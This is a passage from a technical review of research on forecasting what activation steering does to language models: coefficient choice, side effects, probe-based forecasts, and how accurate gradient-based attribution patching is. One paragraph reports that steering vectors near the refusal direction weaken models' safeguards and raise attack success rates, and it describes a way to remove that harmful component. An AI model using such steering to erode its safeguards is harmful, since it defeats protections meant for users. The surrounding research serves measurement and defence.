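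Fan and colleagues measured these stages in 1.4 million steered answers. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts on three small models: Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They used 45 coefficients for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for vectors taken from probes. They left out cases in which the unsteered answer already showed the concept. GPT-5-nano labelled each answer as under-steered, successful or over-steered. On a sample of 600 answers, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83).

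Steering succeeded in only 11% to 23% of cases, depending on the model and type of vector. These rates are averages over all the coefficients tested, many of which were far too weak or too strong, so they understate how often steering can succeed when the coefficient is well chosen for a given prompt. But the success rate across all concepts and prompts was low at every coefficient. Simple formatting, such as writing in capitals or using emojis, was harder to steer than tone or persona. With difference-of-means vectors on Gemma, the success rate was 12% for formatting and similar surface features, 30% for features such as tone, and 27% for personas and topics.

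The curves also had different shapes. Some concepts went from under-steered to over-steered within a narrow range of coefficients, while others changed gradually. A small error in predicting the effective coefficient would therefore ruin the answer for concepts with a narrow range but hardly affect the others. Prompts also made a difference, but a smaller one than concepts did.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the middle stage. In their simplified model, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as the coefficient grows. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens related to it. Over some range of coefficients, therefore, the target tokens are still gaining probability while the others are losing it, and the model hasn't yet collapsed onto a handful of tokens. The peaks occur at different coefficients for different prompts,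 which implies that no single coefficient is best for all prompts.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also derived the effect of a very large coefficient in a full transformer. The added vector becomes much larger than the original activation, and after the final normalisation the output approaches a limit that doesn't depend on the prompt. An answer that ignores the question is one form of over-steering. They checked their predictions on eleven language models, generating the training prompts with an automated method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits.

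### Forecasts from the first few tokens

Fan and colleagues' early predictor, SteerBoost, works as follows:

1. Generate the first six tokens with the vector switched on, then run the model on the same text with it switched off, so that any difference in the activations comes from the vector.
2. Compare the two sets of activations at four token positions and seven layers, from the steered layer to 15 layers later. The comparison covers how far the vector has moved each activation, how much of its original direction the activation has kept, and how closely the activation and the shift align with the vector.
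3. Calculate how these quantities change from token to token, and add the vector's length and the coefficient.
4. Give all of this to a collection of decision trees, which estimates a probability for each of the three outcomes.

Fan and colleagues trained the trees on 120 concepts and kept 30 others for testing. They also held out some prompts for the 120 training concepts. They scored the predictions with macro-F1. For each outcome, F1 combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of its actual cases that the predictor found. Macro-F1 averages this over the three outcomes. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the same outcome can't score above 0.33.

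The table shows the results for difference-of-means vectors, with the range across the three models.

| Information used | Familiar concepts | New concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient and vector length only | 0.68–0.78 | 0.52–0.64 |
| Comparison of activations only | 0.74–0.76 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Everything | 0.80–0.81 | 0.69–0.72 |

The coefficient and the vector's length are the only items a researcher knows before generating anything, so the first row is the closest to a true advance forecast. It does surprisingly well on familiar concepts, reaching 0.78 on Llama, against 0.80 with everything included. A likely reason is that each concept's vector has its own length, so the trees can learn which coefficients worked for that concept on other prompts. That helps little with new concepts, where the score fell to 0.64 on Llama and 0.52 on Gemma. The steered tokens therefore matter most for new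 concepts, where comparing the activations did about as well alone as with the other information added.

The first two tokens carried more than three quarters of the weight in the full predictor, and the direction in which the activations moved mattered more than the distance. Across models and types of vector, the predictor found 87% to 93% of over-steered answers but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful answers as under-steered. It is therefore better at detecting that a coefficient is too high than at confirming that it is high enough. Outcomes were harder to predict for vectors taken from probes, with scores of 0.65 to 0.69 on new concepts.

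Fan and colleagues use the predictor to choose coefficients. They rank the candidates by estimated probability of success, then generate full answers for up to 20 of them, stopping at the first that works. This method found a working coefficient about 98% as often as trying every candidate, with about 11% of the generated tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that starts at the weakest coefficient and stops at the first success.

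For this purpose the probabilities only need to be in the right order. Fan and colleagues don't report whether the probabilities are also calibrated. They may not be, because rare outcomes were given extra weight in training, which tends to make their estimated probabilities too high. The probabilities also estimate whether steering succeeds, not how strong its effect is. Two successful answers count the same even if one uses a single emoji and the other uses ten.

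### Predicting a score

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, predict steering effectiveness as a number. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, with answers that began "I think". A judge scored each answer for the concept and for coherence. The researchers rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them, so an answer with 0.8 for the concept and 0.5 for coherence gets 0.4. The product penalises both under-steering and over-steering.

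Jafari and colleagues base their forecasts mainly on two signals. The first comes from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. They convert it into a branching factor, roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing between. A very low value can indicate that the model is stuck on a few words. The second signal uses KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to check whether steering moved the model's vocabulary towards the words the steering vector favours. The two signals are useful together because a rise in entropy can mean either that more words related to the concept have become likely or that the output is becoming random.

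They summarised the signals for 1,152 combinations of model, concept, vector type, steering method and coefficient. They then trained a random forest, another method based on decision trees, on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.47 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 0.54 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These values imply that always predicting the average score would have given a typical error (root mean square) of about 0.10 with the first judge and 0.17 with the second. The random forest's errors were 0.073 and 0.116, which are lower by roughly a quarter and a third.

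These improvements are useful but modest, and they don't amount to prediction in advance. Jafari and colleagues conclude that internal signals can predict steering effectiveness before the model has generated the full text, but their signals covered all 30 tokens of each answer. By that point, a judge could read the finished answer. Jafari and colleagues also don't report a separate test on new concepts, where Fan and colleagues' predictor lost accuracy. They plot predicted scores against true ones, with the line of equality for reference, but give no calibration slope.

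In their comparison of the two judges, Gemini gave the same answers an average combined score of 0.40 and GPT-4o-mini gave 0.22, although the scores had a correlation of 0.84. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.23 on the raw scores but rose to 0.85 once they had put both judges on a common scale. So the judges largely agreed about which answers were better but not about how good they were. A forecast of effect size that was perfectly calibrated to one judge would therefore be far off for the other, even with the same model and steering.

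### Taking a coefficient to a new setting

Researchers usually choose coefficients on single-turn chat prompts, but people increasingly use language models as agents, which work through many steps with tools and long instructions. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tests whether a coefficient has the same effect in both settings. It varies the coefficient in each setting, fits an S-shaped curve to each set of results, and compares the midpoints, which are the coefficients at which steering has half its full effect.

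For Gemma-3-12B, the midpoint fell 38%, from 2,320 in chat to 1,434 in the agent setting. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose 21%, from 4.84 to 5.85, although this rise was no longer statistically significant under a stricter rule for which coefficients to include. A coefficient tuned in chat could therefore be too strong for one agent and too weak for another.

A common shortcut is to measure the effect in the chat and agent settings at one coefficient and divide one by the other. Pinto found that this ratio depends heavily on the coefficient. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setting was 10 times as large as in chat at one coefficient and 0.84 times as large at another. All five cases that he could score had ratios above 1 at some coefficients and below 1 at others. This makes sense if the effect starts to rise at a lower coefficient in one setting but levels off at a similar height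 in both. The ratio is then very large or very small at low coefficients, where one effect has barely begun to rise, and close to 1 at high ones. A forecast that multiplies every chat effect by the same ratio would be wrong over much of the range.

Pinto also tried to forecast the size and direction of the shift. He built a predictor of how far the midpoint would move, using measurements that didn't require generating steered answers. It ranked the first four models in the correct order, and did so again with five. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, he publicly predicted that its midpoint would rise, and by more than any other model's after adjusting for the models' different scales. A line fitted to the earlier models forecast a rise of 56, but the midpoint fell by 886 (95% interval 806 to 945). The theory behind the predictor implied a slope of 1 between the predictor and the observed shift, but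 the fitted slope was −0.03.

The line extrapolated far beyond the earlier models, as Pinto had flagged, so its error in size is less surprising than its error in direction. The perfect rankings were weak evidence because he had chosen the predictor based on them. He also tried Billa's logit-lens measure on four models, and its squared error was more than 300 times that of predicting the average shift. Billa had never proposed it for this purpose, but the result shows that a measure can rank concepts well within one setting and be useless for predicting how a coefficient carries over to another. Pinto recommends remeasuring the whole dose-response curve in the setting where the model will be used.

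## Can the side effects of steering be predicted?

A steering vector that changes the intended behaviour usually changes others too. The vector for minimal answers, for instance, also made Gemma-3-4B give fewer examples. Ong and colleagues had to measure thousands of these side effects before they could test forecasts of them.

### The cross-effect matrix

They defined 67 behaviours, covering general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. For each behaviour they built a difference-of-means vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B with each vector on 96 prompts, sampling four answers per prompt at each of five coefficients. This produced about 128,000 answers per model, and a judge model graded every answer on all 67 behaviours.

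For each prompt, they fitted a line to the judge's score as a function of the coefficient, and then averaged the slopes:

M(i, j) = average slope of behaviour j's score when steering with vector i

The cross-effect matrix M has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is a slope, and multiplying it by the width of the coefficient range that kept the text fluent gives an effect in judge points. For example, a slope of −10 points per unit of coefficient over a range 0.04 wide gives an effect of −0.4 points. Straight lines fitted reasonably well within this range. Tests rejected linearity for 12% to 23% of prompts, against 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was small.

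Some vectors did not reliably change the behaviour they targeted, which left 52, 52 and 47 working vectors on the three models. Between 33% and 50% of the possible side effects of these vectors were statistically significant, or about 22 to 33 per vector. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. Effects smaller than about 0.1 points were hard to detect, so the median for all real side effects is probably lower. The largest side effect on Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to explain its policies clearly also made it volunteer more suggestions. In a small check, random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual coefficient.

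The side effects also shared a pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers that accounted for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that made answers more elaborate tended to increase initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching together. But about half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, so knowing how wordy a vector makes the model is not enough to predict its other effects.

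### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide

Researchers sometimes check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between a steering vector and the vector for a behaviour they want to protect. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A. Side effects are often asymmetric. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign, and any symmetric measure must get one of the two effects in such a pair wrong. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

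Cosine similarity also predicted side effects poorly overall. Even with an intercept and slope fitted to other behaviours' measured effects, it explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects on new behaviours. The best of several variants explained 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so choosing it would require the measurements the forecast is supposed to replace.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) found similar asymmetries with a different intervention. The researchers represented each behaviour by two directions and removed those directions from the activations, which is closer to ablation than to steering. The overlap between two behaviours' directions helped identify which pairs could affect each other, but some pairs with high overlap had weak effects and some with low overlap had strong ones. Behaviours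 whose directions were close to those behind the model's final decision, such as whether to refuse, often had larger effects on the others. This helps explain the asymmetry, because two behaviours can overlap while only one is close to the decision directions.

The evidence for cosine similarity is better in one area, safety. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between steering vectors and the direction associated with refusal. In five of six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variance in how much the vectors weakened or strengthened the model's safeguards under one type of attack. In the smallest model, it explained 2%. But Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between similarity to the refusal direction and the measured effect on refusal. They graded refusal on prompts that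 weren't designed to defeat safeguards, so both results may be right.

Even where Li and colleagues' relationship was strong, its slope ranged from −37 to −193 across the five models, so a conversion from similarity to effect size fitted on one model could be wrong by a factor of five on another. Within a model, however, different vectors seem to share part of their harm to safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) averaged the harmful component of three vectors and removed it from a fourth vector, which steers sycophancy. This reduced the mean increase in attack success rate from 10.6 to 4.7 percentage points and preserved the intended effect.

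### A forecast from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' alternative to cosine similarity treats the steered behaviour and the measured behaviour differently. It has two parts, both fitted on between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered answers per model:

- The propagation map W is a matrix that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the steered layer. On Gemma-3-4B, it goes from layer 16 to layer 20.
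- The probe r_j is a vector that predicts the judge's score for behaviour j from the later activation.

Steering adds αnv_i to the activation, where v_i is a steering vector of length 1 and n is the typical length of activations at that layer. If the map is right, the later activation changes by αnWv_i. The probe converts this into a change in the score:

predicted change in score j = αn × (Wv_i) · r_j

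Ong and colleagues leave out the scaling factors, because they need only the order and sign of the effects. Their forecast is therefore

forecast(i, j) = (Wv_i) · r_j

This can be asymmetric because a behaviour's steering vector and its probe can point in different directions. Suppose activations have only two numbers and W leaves them unchanged. Behaviour A has steering vector (1, 0) and probe (1, −1), and behaviour B has steering vector (0.6, 0.8) and probe (0.5, 1). The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and each raises its own behaviour's score. Steering towards A also raises B's score, by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5, but steering towards B lowers A's score, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2.

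Ong and colleagues tested the forecast by correlating the predicted and measured ranks of the side effects. They ran one test on new steering vectors and another on new measured behaviours, using only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably in unsteered text. The table gives the range of correlations across both tests and all three models.

| Method | What it requires | Rank correlation |
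|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Steering vectors | 0.14–0.28 |
| Probe without the map | Unsteered text | 0.22–0.34 |
| Propagation forecast | Unsteered text | 0.27–0.39 |
| Probe on the real activation change | Steering with the new vector | 0.27–0.45 |
| Copying the most similar known behaviour | Measured side effects | 0.32–0.52 |
| Measurement reliability | Repeated measurements | 0.79–0.91 |

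The forecast beat plain cosine similarity in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in five, but it still fell far short of the ceiling set by measurement reliability. Across all 67 behaviours, including those with poor probes, its correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the real change in activations helped noticeably on Gemma-3-12B but hardly at all on the other two models. When Ong and colleagues refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlations for new vectors rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A probe trained on ordinary text learns what tends to accompany a behaviour, and steering may move activations in ways that ordinary text rarely does. Refitting fixes much of this, but it requires first steering the model with many other vectors.

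### Predicting direction is easier than predicting size

The forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time for the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Cosine similarity did almost as well on its own strongest predictions, at 66% to 75%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks effects better and can cover behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

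The forecast picked out only about a fifth of the largest 10% of effects. For the ones it picked out, it got the direction right at least 90% of the time.

A much simpler method was better than the propagation forecast at finding the largest effects. Ong and colleagues ranked behaviours by how much they had changed, on average, under other steering vectors. If a researcher used this ranking to choose five behaviours to check for each new vector, between 2.1 and 2.7 of them would be among the model's largest effects, compared with between 1.3 and 1.7 using the propagation forecast.

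The averages are predictive because some behaviours are easy to change whichever vector is used. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the absolute size of side effects, and the choice of steering vector alone 5% to 15%. Calculating the averages requires steering the model many times, so they aren't available for the first vector. But a team that steers the same model repeatedly could measure them once and reuse them, and use the propagation forecast to predict the direction of each effect.

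Total disruption may be easier to predict than its distribution across behaviours. The rank correlation between the length of Wv_i and a vector's average side effect was 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 on the three models. This was partly because Ong and colleagues had set lower steering strengths for more disruptive vectors. Allowing for steering strength reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the lowest was no longer statistically significant.

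Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, also predict total disruption. If steering changes an activation from h to x, their score is

collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Σ is calculated from ordinary activations and gives more weight to changes along directions in which those activations tend to be large, on the assumption that the model uses those directions more. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score's correlation with accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. The score is useful for choosing between steering methods, but because it is a sum of squares, researchers can't use it to predict which behaviour will change or in which direction.

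### Giving the forecast units

A researcher could convert Ong and colleagues' forecast, which they don't present as a calibrated effect size, to judge points by restoring the missing factors, αn, and keeping the probes on the judge's original scale. To predict the effect over the whole fluent range, the researcher would set α to the width of that range. The researcher could then plot observed effects against predicted ones, fit a calibration slope on some vectors, and test it on others.

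There are reasons to expect that slope to differ from 1. Ong and colleagues fitted W with ridge regression, which pulls the map's entries towards zero to avoid overfitting. The penalty that gave the best forecasts was stronger than the one that best reproduced the later activations. The stronger penalty hardly affects rankings, but it would tend to make the predicted effects too small, which would push the slope above 1. Errors in the probes would lower it. A single slope might also fit poorly, because some behaviours are much easier to change than others. Separate slopes could allow for this, but only for behaviours with pilot measurements.

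Rescaling the predictions also can't add information. If the ordinary correlation between predicted and observed effects were 0.35, similar to the rank correlations above, the best-fitting line would explain only about 12% of the variance. Regressing the observed effects on the rescaled predictions would give a slope of 1, but the predictions would vary only about a third as much as the observed effects. Most predictions would therefore be close to the average, including those for many of the side effects a researcher would most want to know about.

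An older method predicts side effects directly in units of feature activation. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 vectors, measured how the average activation of 16,384 features changed in the generated text, and fitted a linear map from steering vectors to these changes. The map applies at a standard steering strength, which they chose by how much the vector worsened the model's predictions of text. They don't report how closely predicted changes matched observed ones for new vectors, so the calibration slope is unknown.

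They did use the map to design new steering vectors, which tests it indirectly. Their vectors averaged 0.36 across nine topics on a measure that combines the intended effect with coherence, compared with 0.22 for difference-of-means vectors. For each vector, they chose the direction that the map predicted would most increase the target feature, with a correction for effects common to all vectors. When they instead inverted the map to solve for the vector that should produce exactly the desired changes, the average score was only 0.12. The map was evidently good enough to find a useful direction, but the poor result from inverting it gives reason to doubt its exact numbers. Inversion can also magnify small errors, so this score doesn't directly measure the map's accuracy.

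### Which features steer cleanly?

Steering with a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a type of trained dictionary, can have a different effect from the one the feature's apparent meaning suggests. Chalnev and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the names of months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, because a year usually comes next.

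In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan predicts how cleanly a feature will steer, rather than which behaviours it will change. He steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two properties, stability and collateral. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the logit change on each text and the mean logit change across texts. Collateral is the number of later features that move by more than a set threshold. When comparing features, he divides this number by the size of the logit change.

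His predictors can be computed without steering the model. They include how close a feature's direction is to those of its nearest neighbours, how often the feature is active alongside others, and how strongly its direction affects the logits when passed directly to the unembedding step. In all four models, these predicted the two properties better on average than the frequency or strength of the feature's activation did.

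Duan then used the predictions to select one group of features that should steer cleanly and one that shouldn't, and compared the two groups on new text. The table shows how well the predictors ranked features, followed by the results for the predicted-clean and predicted-messy groups. "n.s." means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Model | Rank correlation: stability | Rank correlation: collateral count | Stability, clean vs messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean vs messy |
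|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs 0.54 | 3.49 vs 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs 0.80 | 0.68 vs 0.71 (n.s.) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.43 vs 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs 0.21 (n.s.) | 0.21 vs 0.28 |

The predicted-clean features were better in both respects only on GPT-2-small, and the difference in collateral there disappeared when Duan doubled the steering strength. The results were weakest on Gemma-2-2B, where collateral was about 4% lower and the predictors could barely rank features by stability. On Llama-3.1-8B, collateral was about a quarter lower.

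The most useful predictor also differed between models. It was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was on GPT-2-small, while on Llama-3.1-8B the best single predictor of collateral was a feature's direct effect on the logits. So a researcher would have to steer with a sample of features on each new model and refit the predictors before screening the rest. Changing the dictionary can matter too. With a dictionary four times as large on the same Llama model, the properties were still predictable, but selecting features improved stability instead of collateral.

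Duan mostly reports rank correlations, but one of his robustness checks also gives R², which, unlike rank correlation, penalises errors in the size of the predicted values. He first removed the part of stability explained by effect size and the feature's usual activation. On GPT-2-small, the predictors then had a rank correlation of 0.56 with what remained and an R² of 0.41. On Gemma-2-2B, R² was −0.15, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Adding measures of activation strength to the GPT-2-small predictors raised the rank correlation slightly, to 0.59, but R² fell to −92. The average absolute error only doubled, so a few enormous errors probably caused the fall in R².

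## How accurate are gradient-based estimates of an intervention's effect?

Patching every component of a large model takes too much compute to be practical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in the language model Chinchilla 70B for one prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a faster alternative that uses gradients to estimate the effects of patching. The estimates are in the same units as the effects, so researchers can compare the two directly. Most of these comparisons concern patching rather than steering.

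### From a gradient to a predicted effect

Let M(a) be a behavioural measure, such as a logit difference, as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the prompt fixed. Patching changes the activation by δ, the difference between the new activation and the old one. The observed effect is M(a + δ) − M(a). The gradient ∇M lists how fast M rises as each number in the activation rises. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the change:

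M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

The gradient-based estimate is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes that the slope of M stays constant from a to a + δ. If the gradient is (0.5, −0.2) and the activation changes by (2, 1), the predicted effect is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. One backward pass calculates the gradient for every activation, so the method takes two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass.

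For steering, the change is αv, which gives the kind of forecast introduced earlier for features:

predicted effect = α × (∇M · v)

With v = (1, 0.5) and the same gradient, each unit of the coefficient adds 0.4 to the forecast, so a coefficient of 2 again gives 0.8. If the vector is added at several token positions, the total forecast is the sum of the forecasts for each position. Steering doesn't need the second prompt, and one gradient is enough to forecast the effects of any number of vectors and coefficients.

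The gradient-based estimate is proportional to the steering strength α, so it can't predict an effect levelling off or the text becoming incoherent. It also doesn't work directly for a judge's grade of a sampled answer, because the model picks discrete tokens, so the grade doesn't change smoothly with α.

### Why the starting point matters

Suppose each unit of steering coefficient adds exactly 1 to the logit difference between two answers. A gradient-based forecast of the logit difference would then be perfect. But suppose the researcher measures the probability p of the first answer instead. Probability follows an S-shaped curve as the logit difference L rises:

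p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L), with slope p × (1 − p)

On the first prompt, the model starts at L = 0 and p = 0.5. The slope there is 0.25, so the forecast for a coefficient of 4 is a rise of 1.00, which would give an impossible probability of 1.5. The probability actually rises by 0.48, from 0.50 to 0.98. The forecast is about twice the actual rise because the curve is steepest at the starting point and flattens as the probability increases.

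On the second prompt, the model starts at L = −4, where p is 0.018 and the slope is also about 0.018. The forecast for the same coefficient is a rise of 0.07, but the probability again rises by 0.48, to 0.50, which is nearly seven times the forecast. No single scaling factor can correct both forecasts, because they differ by a factor of 14 while the observed effects are identical.

A flat start can also lead to overestimation. From L = 4, the slope is again about 0.018 and the forecast is again 0.07, but the probability is already close to 1 and rises by only 0.018. The forecast is too low if the slope grows between the starting point and the end, and too high if it shrinks.

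### A slope of 0.531

In an early comparison of gradient-based estimates with real patching effects, Syed and colleagues patched the connections between components of a small transformer that completes Python docstrings. They obtained the slope of 0.531 and R² of 0.27 mentioned earlier, and took the slope to mean that attribution patching makes connections look twice as important as they are.

Syed and colleagues' reading requires the estimates to be on the horizontal axis. If the observed effects were there instead, a slope of 0.531 would suggest that the estimates are too small. They say that attribution patching overestimates the effect for the rightmost point in their plot, which suggests that the estimates are on the horizontal axis. They don't state how they fitted the line.

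If they used ordinary least squares, the two figures are enough to work out how the spreads compare. The correlation is the square root of 0.27, or about 0.52, and the slope formula given earlier then implies

spread of observed ÷ spread of predicted = 0.531 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.02

The two spreads are therefore about equal, as in the scrambled example earlier, so scatter alone could produce this slope. The small benefit from using the estimates is more worrying. If the predicted and observed averages were equal, the raw estimates would have reduced squared error by only about 6% compared with predicting the average effect for every connection. The fitted line would have reduced it by 27%.

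Some of the estimates were still clearly too large. Syed and colleagues took the rightmost connection and moved its activation gradually from its original value to the patched one. The change in logit difference flattened out, as it did for the first prompt above, so the initial slope overestimated the total change. Other outliers behaved the same way, including the two others they plot, which are connections that start at the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token. They attribute this to a blend of two tokens' embeddings being an unusual input for the model. A few extreme points like these can also flatten a fitted line, so they don't show that a typical estimate was double the actual effect.

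The method was useful even though its estimated effect sizes were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues ranked connections by estimated effect and compared the top ones with circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. On average over three tasks, the ranking recovered these circuits better than an automated search that used real patching.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. The first arises in attention. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much the head draws on each earlier token. When only one key changes, its weight follows the same S-shaped curve as the probability above.

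If a token's attention weight is 0.98 and a patch lowers its score by 4, the weight falls by 0.48, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.07. The attention is saturated, meaning the weight is so close to its maximum that a very small change in the score hardly affects it, although a large change does. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two ordinary runs of the model.

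The second problem occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues address this by repeating the calculation with one layer's gradient blocked each time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. This makes a component harder to miss, but the result has no sign, so it doesn't show whether an intervention will raise or lower a behaviour.

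They tested both fixes on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found the most important components with fewer runs. Their goal was to rank components and then check the top ones by real patching, so they present no evidence on whether the estimated effect sizes were right. They also warn that the approximation may be worse for whole layers or the residual stream than for single neurons and attention heads, because larger changes can cause more nonlinear responses. This matters for steering, which usually changes the residual stream.

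### Correcting for the curve

One way to handle a curve is to measure its slope at several points. If a researcher moves an activation from its old value to its new one in small steps and averages the gradients along the way, then

effect = average gradient along the path · δ

This method, integrated gradients, becomes exact for a smooth measure as the number of steps grows. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) adapted it to find circuits in GPT-2 small, using five steps between the two prompts' input embeddings. The resulting circuits preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from ordinary attribution patching.

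Their method also works for measures that attribution patching can't estimate, such as the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without an intervention. This divergence is zero when there is no intervention and can't be negative, so its gradient at that point is zero. Attribution patching would therefore predict zero change in this measure for every steering vector.

Averaging gradients is expensive when every component needs its own path. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, it would take about 25 GPU-days per task, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They propose a cheaper correction based on how fast the gradient itself changes. The next term in the Taylor approximation adds this information:

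corrected estimate = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a matrix of how each part of the gradient changes as the activation changes. The correction requires only the product of H and δ, not the whole matrix, and takes roughly three times as long to compute as the ordinary estimate. For steering, the added term would be ½α² × vᵀHv. The predicted effect could then curve as the coefficient grows, but it couldn't level off, because a quadratic curve always turns back or gets steeper eventually.

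If the change is too large for one correction, Zhang and Wang split it into equal steps and recalculate the gradient and the correction at each step. The table shows the results of their formulas for the two prompts from the worked example, both of which have a true effect of 0.48.

| Starting point | Gradient only | Corrected, one step | Corrected, two steps | Corrected, four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
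| L = 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| L = −4 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

The single correction doesn't change the estimate made from L = 0, because the S-shaped curve has no curvature at its midpoint. Four steps bring both estimates close to the true effect.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to flag doubtful estimates. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

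reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |∇M · δ|

Despite its name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. In the worked example, the prompt that starts at L = −4 scores 1.9, a clear warning. The prompt that starts at L = 0 scores 0, although its estimate is twice as large as it should be. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than for rejecting them.

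The curvature that matters for these estimates comes from the whole network. Zhang and Wang found that the whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the patched neuron's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting estimates with the neuron's own curvature gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

### How much the correction helps

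Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in several models. Their measure, top-5 relative error, is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects across all heads. In the names task, the model must work out which of two people receives something, and in the facts task it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
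|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

The correction removed 82% of the error on names for Llama-3.1-8B but only 8% on facts. The two tasks used different patches. For names, the second prompt mentioned a different name, while for facts it had a random token in the third position. Random tokens can't fully explain the gap, because a year-comparison task also used them, and there the five-step correction cut the error for Llama from 19.51% to 6.51%.

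On Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Five steps brought the error only slightly below its original level. This is odd, because more steps should eventually make the estimate exact. Integrated gradients also remained inaccurate, with an error of 17.26% after 10 steps and 18.47% after 35. On facts, its error for Gemma-2-2B was still about 41% after 10 steps. Curvature may therefore not be the only cause of these errors. Some other difference between the estimates and the measured effects could be responsible, but Zhang and Wang don't identify one.

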